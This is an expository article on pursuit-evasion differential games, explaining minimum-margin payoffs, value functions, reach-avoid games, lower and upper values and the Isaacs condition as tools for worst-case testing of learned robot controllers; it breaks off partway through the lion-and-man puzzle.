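# Minimax pursuit-evasion games and their value functions as tests of learned controllers

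## Pursuer, evader and the worst case

A pursuit-evasion game is a mathematical model of a chase. The pursuer steers to bring two moving bodies together, and the evader steers to keep them apart. Mathematicians working for the US military began studying these games around 1950, with missiles and aircraft in mind. Roboticists now use some of the same games to test how well a computer-trained controller performs against an opponent who plays as well as the rules allow. The evader represents the controller under test, and the pursuer represents whatever might defeat it.

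### Two robots on a floor

In *MADR*, Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues (2025) set up a small version of the game modelled on two TurtleBots, which are wheeled research robots. Each robot drives at a constant half a metre per second and controls only its steering. It can turn by at most 1.9 radians (about 109 degrees) per second, so its tightest circle has a radius of about 26 centimetres. The floor measures six metres by four. The pursuer wins if it comes within 0.36 metres of the evader (the capture radius) before three seconds have passed (the horizon of the game). Otherwise, the evader wins.

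Six numbers describe the situation at any moment: two coordinates and a heading for each robot. Together they make up the state, x. The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes, and in their general form they read

$$\dot{x} = f(x, u, d)$$

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, u is the input that the evader chooses and d is the input that the pursuer chooses. Here both inputs are steering rates. LaValle (2020), in *Differential Game Theory*, uses the same form, with different letters, for any game that two players play in continuous time. Both inputs have bounds, and the bounds do real work: against a pursuer who could do anything at all, every evader would lose and there would be nothing to study. The game is also zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so neither has a reason to bargain or hold back.

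A policy is a rule that turns the current state into an action. "Turn hard left whenever the pursuer is close behind on the right" is a poor rule, and it covers only some states. A neural network that takes in the six numbers and outputs a steering rate is a complete policy because it gives an action for every state.

The question is then which states let the evader avoid capture whatever the pursuer does. Some cases need no theory. If the robots start nose to nose, 40 centimetres apart, they close the last four centimetres in about a twenty-fifth of a second, before either has turned by as much as five degrees, so the evader cannot escape. If they start five metres apart, even a head-on rush by both leaves two metres between them when time runs out, so the evader is safe. The boundary lies between these cases, and near it the outcome depends on small differences in heading and on whether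 each side steers correctly from the first instant. *An Improved Level Set Method for Reachability Problems in Differential Games* (2021) poses the same problem from the pursuer's side, for two flight vehicles, which is to find every starting state from which the pursuer can bring about a collision. The answer to either version is a set of states rather than a score.

### What an average score leaves out

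A learned policy comes from training rather than derivation. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a program plays many runs, collects a numerical reward in each and adjusts its policy to raise the total. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) gives the usual objective as the average reward over starting states and chance. The obvious test also measures an average, the share of further runs in which the finished policy succeeds.

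Such a test can miss rare failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that it takes at least 1/ε runs to be confident that a failure rate is below ε. One of their agents had to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, a test of 10,000 random starts would have about a 90% chance of showing no falls. They trained a second network to predict failures, using data from earlier, clumsier versions of the agent, and used its predictions to choose the starts. This cut the median number of episodes needed to find a fall from 110,000 to 33.

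Their adversary chose only the starting position, and the rest was random, whereas a pursuer makes choices throughout the run. Adding more runs doesn't solve this problem, because the result depends on which opponent the controller faces. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) gives an example with one evader and two cooperating pursuers on a square field with a round obstacle in the middle. The learned evader escaped in all 50 trials against pursuers using a standard planner, which simulates many randomly varied manoeuvres and favours the ones that turn out best. Learned pursuers caught the same evader 42% of the time. The first result alone would have made the evader look close to perfect. The 42% is also hard to interpret, since some of those starting positions may have been hopeless for any evader.

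Teoh and colleagues removed that ambiguity in the two-robot game, where they could compute the true solution on a grid. They took 100 starts from which, according to that solution, the evader can escape, but only narrowly. One of the evaders came from ISAACS (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety), which trains a controller and an adversary against each other. A weak learned pursuer caught this evader from 20 of the starts, the pursuer trained by ISAACS from 32, and the pursuer that followed the computed solution from 60. A test against only its training partner would therefore have missed nearly half of the losses. The grid solution also has errors, because the computed evader lost to the computed pursuer from 10 of these starts, where a perfect evader would have lost from none. These errors account for some of the 60 losses, but not most.

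A policy that does well in training can break in this way partly because a good opponent does not keep to situations that the training data cover. The 2021 paper *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* describes a game in which an attacking car tries to reach a goal before an identical defender catches it. The experimenters took starts from which the learned attacker had beaten the learned defender, and searched through other actions the defender could have taken. They found a successful defence from 33% of those starts. In one case they examined, the defender's action led to a combination of positions that had seldom come up in training, where the network was wrong about who was winning.

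Results from the board game Go suggest that a program can be very strong on average and still lose to an opponent trained to exploit it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo, which plays far better than any human. The programs won more than 97% of their games by luring KataGo into blunders, though they did not play Go well. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) gave KataGo extra training on examples of the attack, after which it never lost to the original attacker. But training the attacker further, with 8% of the computation used for the defence, raised its win rate from zero to 92%. Even after nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, a fresh attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation won 81% of its games against the final defender.

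Tseng and colleagues could judge a defence only by training new attackers against it. Even if all of those attackers had failed, another might still have succeeded. The same limit applies to simulation-based testing in general. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues distinguish searching for a disturbance that makes a system fail from estimating the probability of failure. The search can prove that a controller is unsafe from some state, but not that it is safe. Proving safety requires a method that accounts for every permitted input at once. Reachability analysis attempts this by computing the states that a system can be driven into. *Algorithms for Validation*, a recent textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers it alongside sampling methods.

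### Opponents, wind and other drivers

*An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia, 2020) describes the theory as a way to avoid the assumptions about an opponent's behavior that much work on pursuit starts from. Each side looks for a strategy that guarantees it a result whatever the other side does. The other side need not be hostile, or even an agent. Teoh and colleagues list wind, sensor noise, an opposing robot and a human as things the pursuer's input can represent. That input can also represent another driver who wants to avoid a collision but might do something stupid, or model error, the difference between a robot's actual motion and the motion its equations predict, provided that an engineer can bound that difference.

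How to interpret the result, however, depends on what fills the opponent's role. An opponent who adapts may find the worst reply, as the attackers in Go did. Gusts of wind are not chosen to defeat the controller, and a controller that plans as if they were will stay far from obstacles and may refuse manoeuvres that would almost always have succeeded. Ganai and colleagues count this excess caution among the field's open problems. The interpretation depends just as much on the assumed bounds, because a guarantee against winds up to a certain strength does not cover stronger ones.

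Engineers can deliberately set generous bounds. In one hardware trial, Teoh and colleagues flew a small drone against a humanoid robot controlled by a human operator. The drone's model of the game gave the humanoid roughly the agility of another drone. This model was cautious because it overstated what a walking robot can do, but the humanoid's knee still hit the drone occasionally.

### The missile question and the homicidal chauffeur

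The theory began with the question of how a missile should chase an aircraft. Rufus Isaacs, an engineer turned mathematician, joined the RAND Corporation in 1948, when it was a research body working largely for the US Air Force. MacTutor's biography, *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, reproduces his account of discussions there about the problem. Someone would propose a scheme, such as flying a collision course or holding a constant bearing, and someone else would describe a dodge that made the missile miss. Isaacs concluded that "the question was unanswerable unless one also asked" for the aircraft's best way of evading.

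His first paper on pursuit games, *Games of Pursuit*, dates from November 1951. In one of its examples, a police car chases a fugitive on foot through a grid of streets, at twice the fugitive's speed but unable to turn left. In another, which became famous as the homicidal chauffeur problem, a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large empty parking lot, and the pedestrian can only hope to hold out until rescue comes. The car is faster but cannot turn tightly, whereas the pedestrian can change direction at once. The pedestrian therefore cannot escape by running in a straight line, but may escape by stepping aside too late for the car to follow. LaValle compares this to a bullfighter and a charging bull. Whether the driver can force a hit depends on the two speeds, the car's turning circle, the distance that counts as a hit and the starting positions. Once the first three are fixed,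 the starting positions determine who wins.

According to Weintraub and colleagues, the homicidal chauffeur story also served as a publishable substitute for military problems. The game was a hard mathematical problem in its own right. Antony Merz wrote his doctoral thesis on it and found two kinds of special curve in the solution that Isaacs had not described. In their survey *Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (2011), Patsko and Turova rank it among the best-known model problems in the field.

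The early enthusiasm at RAND faded. Isaacs recalled colleagues saying "Too hard" and "Not rigorous", and a journal rejected the 1951 paper, a decision he later thought was deserved. Breitner (2003), in *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*, dates four summarising memoranda to the end of 1954 and the beginning of 1955, when Isaacs was leaving. RAND's *Differential Games I* introduces the subject through games of pursuit, battle and aiming, and Isaacs (1954), in *Differential Games II*, turns to the formal definition. The basic notion of a best strategy also needed care, because a player may not have one. In *The Problem of Aiming and Evasion*, a separate RAND paper about shooting at a target that manoeuvres to spoil prediction, Isaacs reports that the evader has a best strategy and the marksman has none.

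The memoranda grew into the first four chapters of *Differential Games*, which Isaacs published in 1965. In the preface, reprinted in MacTutor's *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games*, he explains that he called the two players Pursuer and Evader whatever the game was about, even though this made some readers think the theory covered only chases. He also treated control theory, the study of how to steer a system towards a goal, as the special case with one player. In 1969 he complained that people still missed the main point, that two players with opposite purposes must each allow for the other's reasoning. The complaint applies well to the tests described above. Weintraub and colleagues note that once every player but one has a fixed control law, the game becomes a one-player problem. An evader that trains against a single unchanging pursuer is solving that easier problem, however many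 runs it plays.

Isaacs saw an application to safety early on, when he studied how aircraft and ships avoid collisions while at Hughes Aircraft. He found that the same mathematics covered the case where both parties cooperate. Later engineers treated disturbances as the opponent and used the theory to compute safe sets, the states from which a vehicle can stay safe despite any disturbance within given bounds. Ganai and colleagues cite work on drones in wind, and on related methods for F-16 fighters and four-legged robots. The traditional way of computing these sets covers the state space with a grid, and the computation grows so fast with each added state variable that, according to Ganai and colleagues, the method has been practical only up to about six variables. Learned approximations can handle more, but beyond six variables there is usually no exact answer to check them against.

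### A problem with a known answer

A benchmark, in the strict sense, is a problem whose correct answer is known from a method other than the one being tested. A tournament among learned players doesn't qualify, because it only ranks them against each other and can overrate them all if they share a weakness, as an evader and its training partner may. When the answer is known, a tester can tell for any starting position whether a captured evader made a mistake or could not have escaped.

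Few pursuit-evasion games offer this, because the answer has to come from a full mathematical analysis or from a grid fine enough to trust. The most useful one is a variant of the chauffeur problem in which the evader, instead of going on foot, drives a car identical to the pursuer's. According to *HJ-Gauss* (2026), Merz analysed this game thoroughly in 1972, and Mitchell established it in 2020 as a benchmark for programs that compute the set of states from which the pursuer can force capture.

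## The payoff is the smallest distance reached during the chase

Judging who should win from a given start requires a rule that assigns a single number, called the payoff, to a whole chase. In a pursuit-evasion game, the pursuer tries to make the payoff small and the evader tries to make it large, so the choice of payoff determines what counts as playing well. When the question is whether the two bodies collide, the payoff is the smallest distance between them during the chase.

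The margin function ℓ(x) measures the distance to failure in state x. Here it is the separation minus the capture radius, so it is positive while the evader is free and zero or negative at capture. For a chase that starts in state x with τ seconds to go, the minimum payoff is

$$J = \min_{0 \le s \le \tau} \ell(x(s))$$

where x(s) is the state s seconds after the start. A single bad instant can fix J, and no amount of comfortable running before or after it will raise the number again.

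### Other ways to score a chase

Suppose the capture radius is 1 and an observer records the separation four times in each of two runs. The pursuer catches the evader in the first run but not in the second.

| Payoff | Separations 5, 5, 0.5, 5 | Separations 2, 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of separations | 15.5 | 8 |
| Average separation | 3.875 | 2 |
| Separation at the end | 5 | 2 |
| Capture time | third reading | never |
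| Smallest margin | −0.5 | 1 |

An evader trained to maximise the sum, as reinforcement learning usually does with rewards, would learn to play the first run. Discounting, which gives later rewards smaller weights, doesn't reverse the order at any discount rate. Stopping the run at capture doesn't either, since the first three readings already add up to 10.5. A penalty for capture works only if it is large enough. Here it has to exceed 7.5, but in a run with 99 readings of 5 and one capture, it would have to exceed 295.5. The sum can also be infinite when the maximum is not. Komaee's *Optimal Control With Maximum Cost Performance Measure* gives the example of a power converter whose output voltage never quite settles at its target. Over an endless run, the errors add up without limit, but the largest error is finite.

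The distance at the end of the chase is the wrong measure for collisions, because two vehicles that have hit each other may be far apart a few seconds later. It suits tasks such as being in a rendezvous area at a set time, an example from *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026).

Capture time is a stronger alternative. It is the typical payoff in pursuit-evasion games, according to *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games* (Bernhard, 2015), and it sorts the two runs correctly. Isaacs separated the question of whether the pursuer can force capture, which he called the game of kind, from the question of how long capture takes, a game of degree played among the states where capture is possible. Capture time is a good measure for the game of degree, but it is infinite for every escape,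 whether the pursuer missed by a centimetre or a kilometre. It can also jump between neighbouring states, and Bernhard notes that it usually does so somewhere even inside the region where the pursuer wins. Over a fixed horizon, the best achievable minimum margin has no such jumps if the margin function is continuous and the dynamics are well behaved, as Hirsch and colleagues prove for a wider family of payoffs. This continuity helps when computing the margin on a grid or fitting a neural network to it, since both methods interpolate between sampled points.

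### What the sign and the size of the value mean

The value V(τ, x) is the minimum payoff that results when both sides play as well as possible. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, define it in essentially this way:

$$V(\tau, x) = \min_{\delta}\ \max_{u}\ \min_{0 \le s \le \tau} \ell(x(s))$$

Here u ranges over everything the evader may do during the chase, and δ ranges over the pursuer's non-anticipative strategies, which are rules that answer the evader's past and present actions but not its future ones. (Strictly, the outer minimum and maximum are an infimum and a supremum, since a best choice may not exist.)

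If V is positive, the evader has a reply to every pursuer strategy that keeps the margin above zero until time runs out. If V is negative, the pursuer has a strategy that captures the evader whatever the evader does. V = 0 is usually counted as capture by convention. The backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the pursuer can force capture in the remaining time, is then the set where V ≤ 0.

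The size of V also measures how safe or how lost a state is. Enlarging the capture radius by half a metre lowers ℓ by half a metre in every state, and so lowers V by the same amount. A state with V = 0.5 therefore stays safe until the capture radius has grown by half a metre. One solution covers every capture radius, provided that the radius affects nothing else in the game. Bernhard describes the same idea in terms of varying the size of the capture set, which turns a yes-or-no question about capture into a question of degree.

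This interpretation depends on ℓ being a distance. Any continuous function that is positive in the same states gives essentially the same division into lost and safe states, but the size of the values depends on which function is used. In a game from *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (Li, Verma and colleagues, 2026), the evader loses when the pursuer comes within 0.25 or when the evader's energy advantage runs out. There ℓ is the smaller of the remaining distance and the remaining advantage, so a value of 0.1 might refer to either. Akametalu and colleagues cap ℓ at a fixed maximum because they solve the game on a bounded region, so very safe states can all have the same value.

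Sign conventions also differ. Ganai and colleagues use the largest violation during a run instead of the smallest margin. Their violation score is zero wherever there is no violation, so every safe state has the value zero and a narrow escape scores the same as a wide one. If the violation were −ℓ instead, their payoff would be the smallest margin with its sign reversed.

### Two runners on a line

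In a minimal example, two people start 5 metres apart on a straight line and can run in either direction along it. The pursuer can run at up to 3 metres per second and the evader at up to 2. The capture radius is 1 metre. Let r be the evader's position minus the pursuer's, so the gap is |r| and the margin is ℓ(r) = |r| − 1.

If the pursuer runs flat out towards the evader, the gap shrinks by at least 1 metre every second until they meet, whatever the evader does. The smallest gap within τ seconds is then at most |r| − τ, or zero if that is negative. If the evader runs flat out away from the pursuer, the gap shrinks by at most 1 metre every second, whatever the pursuer does, so the smallest gap is at least that same number. Each runner can guarantee this result and neither can guarantee a better one, which gives

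$$V(\tau, r) = \max(|r| - \tau,\ 0) - 1$$

It doesn't matter here which runner has to commit first, though in some games it does.

From a gap of 5 metres, the value is 4 with no time left, 3 with one second to go and 0 with four seconds to go, so the pursuer can force capture at τ = 4. With five seconds the value reaches −1, and it stays there for longer chases because the gap cannot fall below zero. The tube at time to go τ contains every position with |r| ≤ 1 + τ, so it grows by a metre on each side for every extra second. The capture time can still be recovered from V as the smallest τ at which V stops being positive, which is |r| − 1 seconds for any start outside the capture radius.

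At a slightly larger gap of 5.5 metres, with four seconds to go, V is 0.5 and the evader can escape, but it has little room for error. If it first stands still for s seconds while the pursuer charges, the value drops to 0.5 − 2s. The value reaches zero after a quarter of a second, so a controller that starts from this state has to act correctly almost at once.

With the speeds swapped, the evader is faster and can widen the gap by running away, so the smallest gap is the one at the start. The value is V(τ, r) = |r| − 1 for every τ, and the pursuer wins only if the evader starts within the capture radius. Equal speeds give the same formula. If the payoff used the final separation instead, it could wrongly count a capture as an escape. An evader that starts half a metre away has already been caught, but after four seconds it can be 4.5 metres away, which would give a payoff of 3.5 metres.

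### Working backwards one step at a time

Most games don't yield to an argument this short, but a computer can build the value backwards from the end. Divide the chase into N steps and number them k = 0, 1, …, N. At the last step no time is left, so V(x, N) = ℓ(x). Before that,

$$V(x, k) = \min\Big(\ell(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{d} V(x', k+1)\Big)$$

where x′ is the state that follows x when the evader chooses u and the pursuer chooses d. The worst margin from now on is either the present margin or the worst one still to come, whichever is smaller. Akametalu and colleagues use this recursion, counting steps from the end, and its result approaches the continuous-time value as the steps become shorter.

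With four steps of one second each, the line game ends with V(r, 4) = |r| − 1. One step earlier, the evader does best to move 2 metres away, and the pursuer to follow by up to 3 metres. This shortens the gap by 1 metre or closes it entirely, so V(r, 3) = max(|r| − 1, 0) − 1. Each further step back subtracts another metre from |r| inside the maximum, which gives V(r, 0) = max(|r| − 4, 0) − 1. At r = 5 this is zero, as before. Under best play from there, the gap runs through 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the margin through 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, but the value is 0 at every step because the evader cannot stop the margin from falling to 0 by the end.

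The outer minimum in the recursion preserves a capture that happens partway through the chase. In a recorded run with distances 5, 5, 0.5, 5, no choices remain, and the last margin is 4. One step earlier, the smaller of −0.5 and 4 is −0.5, and this value carries back unchanged to the start. Without the outer minimum, the 4 would carry back instead and the run would look safe. The outer minimum has the same effect in the line game with a faster evader, where the best next margin is |r|, one more than the present margin, and the minimum brings the result back to |r| − 1.

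The recursion checks the margin only at each step, so the steps must be short. If two runners start 2.5 metres apart and sprint past each other at a combined 5 metres per second, they are 2.5 metres apart again one second later, and one-second steps would miss the capture.

When the game has no end, the recursion drops k and has V(x) on both sides. This equation has more than one solution, as Komaee shows for the single-player version and Akametalu and colleagues find for the game. With a faster evader, |r| − 1 is a solution, but so is the constant −10, which would make every state lost. The present margin is never below −1, so with V = −10 the minimum is always −10. Starting the recursion from ℓ avoids the false solutions. Discounting also does so, by giving an equation with only one solution, but it changes the value slightly.

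### A payoff outside the standard forms

Control theory mostly deals with costs that accumulate over time, depend on the final state, or combine the two. Molina, Rapaport and Ramírez (2022), in *Equivalent Formulations of Optimal Control Problems with Maximum Cost and Applications*, point out that a maximum over time fits none of these forms, so the standard optimality conditions and solvers don't apply directly. One of their remedies is to add the maximum so far as an extra state variable. For a chase, that variable would be the smallest margin so far, and its final value would be the payoff. In the run with separations 5, 5, 0.5, 5, the variable would take the values 4, 4, −0.5, −0.5.

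The extra variable also shows that the minimum payoff gives the evader no reason to stay farther away than the smallest margin so far. After an early near miss with a margin of 0.2, the evader's payoff cannot exceed 0.2 however well it plays afterward. It could let the margin shrink to 0.3 later without lowering its payoff, and a policy that did so would still be optimal from the original start. The recursion avoids this if the evader uses V to choose its action anew in each state, because V depends only on future margins. *Back to the Future* (2021) applies the same idea to a broader class of games. It defines solutions that stay optimal as the run unfolds by scoring each remaining part of the run without the states already visited.

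The direct mathematical treatment is older. Fisac, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints*, credit Barron and Ishii with the detailed study of control problems whose cost is a maximum. Barron and Ishii published *The Bellman Equation for Minimizing the Maximum Cost* in 1989, and a year later Barron extended the theory to two opposing players in *Differential Games with Maximum Cost*. A minimum payoff is the same problem with the signs reversed. Fisac and colleagues later studied games in which a player must reach a target as well as survive.

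### Reaching a target without failing first

An evader that only has to survive can win by running away for ever. Many controllers also have somewhere to go. In a reach-avoid game, one side must reach a target before time runs out and must not fail on the way. Let g(x) be positive inside the target and negative outside it. With the signs used here, the payoff is

$$J_{RA} = \max_{0 \le s \le \tau}\ \min\Big\{ g(x(s)),\ \min_{0 \le q \le s} \ell(x(q)) \Big\}$$

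For each moment s, the inner part takes the smaller of two values, the player's position relative to the target at s and the worst margin up to s. The payoff is the largest of these results over all s. It is positive exactly when, at some moment, the player is inside the target and has not yet failed.

Suppose a run has margins of 4, 2, 1 and −0.5, and g takes the values −3, −1, 2 and 3. Taking the smaller of g and the lowest margin so far at each reading gives −3, −1, 1 and −0.5. The payoff is the largest of these, 1. The player reached the target at the third reading, so the failure at the fourth doesn't count. If the player had failed before reaching the target, reaching it later could not have made the payoff positive. Fisac and colleagues also define a stricter version in which the player must avoid failure for the whole game. Its payoff is the smaller of the best g and the worst ℓ,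 which is −0.5 for this run. The right version depends on whether the task ends when the player reaches the target.

In the two-player example, an attacker moves freely in a square and a defender moves along a vertical line. The attacker can move at speed 2 and the defender at speed 3. The attacker has to reach a rising target without coming within 0.1 of the defender or hitting an obstacle that grows downwards. It can go round the obstacle at the top or the bottom. If the defender starts near the bottom, it can close the lower route, but the attacker can still win from many starting positions near the top. If the defender starts near the top, the lower route stays open, but the attacker can use it from fewer starting positions because the passage is narrowing and the target is moving away.

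Earlier methods for moving targets treated time as an extra state variable. Solving this game that way took about 1 hour and 50 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for the method of Fisac and colleagues, which needs only the three position variables. The two methods produced sets of winning starts that agreed to within one grid cell.

Solving simple tasks separately and combining their values can give the wrong value for a more complicated task, as Hirsch and colleagues show with a small example. A point starts at −2 on a line and moves for four seconds. The controller can push it to the right at a speed between 0 and 1, and the opponent can add any velocity between −1 and 1. The controller succeeds if the point enters the interval between −1 and 1 at any time, or if it is anywhere to the left of 1 at the end. The opponent can keep the point out of the interval by pushing left throughout, or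 make it finish at 2 or beyond by pushing right throughout, so the controller loses each task on its own. But a point that finishes at 1 or beyond must have crossed the interval, so the opponent cannot prevent both, and the controller wins the combined task whatever either side does. The combined task has a positive value although both separate values are negative, so the payoff has to express the whole task before anyone solves the game.

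## Who reacts to whom, and when the game has a value

The value assumes that both sides play as well as possible. The meaning of this is clear in chess, where players take turns, but in a chase both players steer at every instant. If one player's best steering depends on what the other is doing at that instant, the value may depend on which player knows the other's choice.

### What each player may know

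In open-loop play, a player picks its whole input signal at the start and carries it out without observing the other player. Suppose the two runners from the last section start 5 metres apart again, with the same speeds and capture radius, but in an open field. If the pursuer commits to a straight run at the evader's starting position, the evader can run sideways and stay at least about 2.8 metres away. A pursuer that keeps watching the evader and always runs straight at it still captures it within four seconds, as on the line. In *An Efficient Algorithm for a Visibility-Based Surveillance-Evasion Game*, Takei, Tsai and colleagues let one player commit to a whole path and the other respond to it. They accept the handicap to the player who commits because they can then compute on the floor plan alone, without a grid over every pair of positions.

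In state feedback, a player's input depends on the current state, so a policy as defined earlier is a state-feedback rule. This is a natural way to model a robot, but it makes the theory difficult. Many games need policies that jump from one action to another, as Bernhard explains, and the equations of motion may then have no solution, or several. For example, an evader that steers hard left or hard right depending on which side the pursuer is on could end up reversing its steering continually.

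Around 1970, Roxin, Varaiya, Elliott and Kalton developed the non-anticipative strategy to get around this. For the pursuer, it is a map δ that takes the evader's entire input signal and returns an input signal for the pursuer. If two evader signals agree up to time s, the pursuer's responses to them must also agree up to time s. The pursuer therefore cannot respond to a difference before it appears, but can respond the instant it does. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) calls this an "instantaneous informational advantage". Without this restriction, the pursuer could use the evader's future inputs, which *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) rejects as a model of real controllers.

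### The lower and the upper value

Either player can have the advantage, so a game has two candidate values:

$$V^-(\tau,x) = \inf_{\delta}\ \sup_{u(\cdot)}\ J\big(u(\cdot),\,\delta[u(\cdot)]\big), \qquad V^+(\tau,x) = \sup_{\mu}\ \inf_{d(\cdot)}\ J\big(\mu[d(\cdot)],\,d(\cdot)\big)$$

In the lower value V⁻, defined in the last section, the pursuer reacts to the evader. In the upper value V⁺, the evader reacts to the pursuer through its own non-anticipative strategy μ. V⁻ is never larger than V⁺. When the two are equal, the game has a value, which is the same whichever player reacts.

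In V⁻ the pursuer has the information advantage even though the order of the symbols has it choosing first, because it chooses a rule that specifies a response to every evader input. According to Mitchell (2020), in *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution*, both sides know the state at each instant, but the evader also knows how the pursuer would respond to any input, while the pursuer also knows the input the evader has actually chosen. Similarly, someone who always plays second at rock-paper-scissors can publish the rule "paper against rock, scissors against paper, rock against scissors" in advance and still win every round.

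If the pursuer had to commit to a fixed input signal first, the evader would have the advantage. Teoh and colleagues write the discrete-time version of their game as a minimum over the pursuer's whole input sequence, followed by a maximum over the evader's. Taken literally, that formula would let the evader see all of the pursuer's future moves, but their procedure searches over one side's inputs while the other side acts on the current state.

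Mitchell and colleagues give the pursuer the advantage for two reasons. First, although state feedback would describe their controllers better, it does not lead as easily to a differential equation for the value. Second, the extra information can only lower the value, so it can add states to the backward reachable tube but never remove any. Any error from this choice is therefore false-unsafe, meaning that a safe state is classified as losing. The opposite error would send a vehicle into a collision. The choice makes the analysis more cautious, which can be excessive when d stands for something like an unknown but fixed mass, because the pursuer may change the mass from one instant to the next in response to the steering.

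### A state that is both lost and safe

In some games the choice changes who wins. Let the state be the margin itself, so that ℓ(x) = x, and let it change at the rate

$$\dot{x} = |u - d| - \tfrac{1}{4}, \qquad 0 \le u \le 1,\quad 0 \le d \le 1$$

The evader wants the two inputs to differ, and the pursuer wants them to match. The game starts at x = 0.2 and lasts two seconds.

If the pursuer reacts, it copies u. The margin then falls at its maximum rate of 0.25 per second, passes zero after 0.8 seconds and ends at −0.3. So V⁻ = −0.3, and the state is lost.

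If the evader reacts, it answers any d up to 0.5 with u = 1 and any larger d with u = 0. The inputs then always differ by at least 0.5, so the margin grows by at least 0.25 every second. The margin is therefore smallest at the start, when it is 0.2, and no play can raise the minimum above that starting value. So V⁺ = 0.2, and the same state is safe.

The pursuer's advantage from reacting is not always small, although CMU Intent Lab's *FAQs* describe it that way and call the resulting unsafe set slightly more conservative. With two seconds left in this game, every state up to x = 0.5 is lost if the pursuer reacts, but only the states up to x = 0 are lost if the evader does.

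### The Isaacs condition

The two values agree if the order of choice makes no difference at any single instant. The Isaacs condition states this for every state x and every vector p:

$$\max_{u}\ \min_{d}\ p\cdot f(x,u,d) \;=\; \min_{d}\ \max_{u}\ p\cdot f(x,u,d)$$

Here p · f is the rate at which a quantity with gradient p changes along the motion. In the equation for the value, p is the gradient of V, and the left side is called the Hamiltonian. On the left side, the pursuer sees u before choosing d, and on the right side, the evader sees d before choosing u. In the game above, with p = 1, the left side is −1/4 and the right side is 1/4, so the condition fails.

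It holds whenever the dynamics split into a part for each player:

$$f(x,u,d) = f_0(x) + f_1(x,u) + f_2(x,d)$$

Each input then appears in a term of its own, and both sides of the condition equal

$$p\cdot f_0(x) + \max_u\, p\cdot f_1(x,u) + \min_d\, p\cdot f_2(x,d)$$

In the game with two TurtleBots, each robot's steering changes only its own heading, so the dynamics split between the two players' inputs. The evader's best input at any moment therefore doesn't depend on the pursuer's input at that moment, and seeing it would not help. Bernhard notes that pursuit-evasion games typically have this form because each body moves under its own controls. Mitchell adds that for such dynamics non-anticipative play is equivalent to state feedback, so the theory describes players who see only the current state.

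Splitting is sufficient for the condition but not necessary. If the state moves at the rate u times d and both inputs can take any value between −1 and 1, the condition holds even though the inputs interact. It fails if each player can choose only −1 or 1, an example Fleming and Hernández–Hernández give in *Mixed Strategies for Deterministic Differential Games*. The player who reacts can then choose the direction of motion, whereas in the continuous version the other player can stop the motion by choosing zero.

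Under the Isaacs condition, mathematicians have also proved what Bernhard calls a theorem of the alternative for nearly every class of pursuit-evasion game of interest. From each starting state in these games, either the pursuer can force capture or the evader can guarantee escape.

### What randomised play changes

When the condition fails, the game can still have a value if the players hide their choices from each other. In the game with rate |u − d| − 1/4, suppose the evader tosses a coin every hundredth of a second to choose between 0 and 1. If the pursuer has to pick d without seeing the result, the inputs differ by d or 1 − d with equal chance, so the average difference is 1/2 whatever d is. The margin then rises by 1/4 per second on average, which is the fastest rise an evader can guarantee by reacting to the pursuer. After two seconds the average margin is 0.7, with a standard deviation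 of at most about 0.07, and faster coin tosses reduce the spread.

Buckdahn, Li and Quincampoix (2012), in *Value Function of Differential Games without Isaacs Conditions*, prove a general result of this kind for games scored on the final state. They divide the game into short intervals, let the players randomise independently in each one, and let each player respond only to what happened in earlier intervals. As the intervals shrink, the lower and upper values converge to the same number. Fleming and Hernández–Hernández point out that this number can lie strictly between the original lower and upper values. In their example with the inputs −1 and 1, the average drift is zero when both players choose their inputs by tossing coins.

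Learning methods for games in discrete time often let both players randomize their actions. *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation* (2026), for example, assigns each state the value of a payoff table under such randomized play.

Randomising weakens the guarantee, however. A pursuer that happened to guess every coin toss would still win, so the evader is safe with high probability but not against every permitted input. If the pursuer can see each toss before it acts, randomising gives the evader no protection.

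### The lion and the man

Even when the dynamics split, the definitions can give strange results if capture means exact contact. The standard example, which mathematicians have discussed since at least the 1930s, is the puzzle of whether a lion can catch a man in a closed circular arena when both are points with the same top speed.

An early argument that a lion can always catch a man in a circular arena wrongly assumes that the man stays at the edge, as Besicovitch showed in 1952. *Lion and Man* (Bollobás, Leader and Walters, 2009) retells the argument. The lion starts at the centre and always stays on the line from the centre to the man. If the man runs along the edge, the lion meets him by the time he has covered a quarter of the circle.

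Besicovitch's man runs in a series of straight dashes. Each dash is at right angles to the line from the centre to the man, and he chooses the side away from the lion. (If the lion is on that line, either side will do.) He runs directly away from the line at full speed, and the lion starts on the line or beyond it, so it cannot reach him during the dash. If the dash lasts for time tᵢ at speed 1, Pythagoras' theorem gives his new distance from the centre:

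$$r_{i+1}^2 = r_i^2 + t_i^2$$

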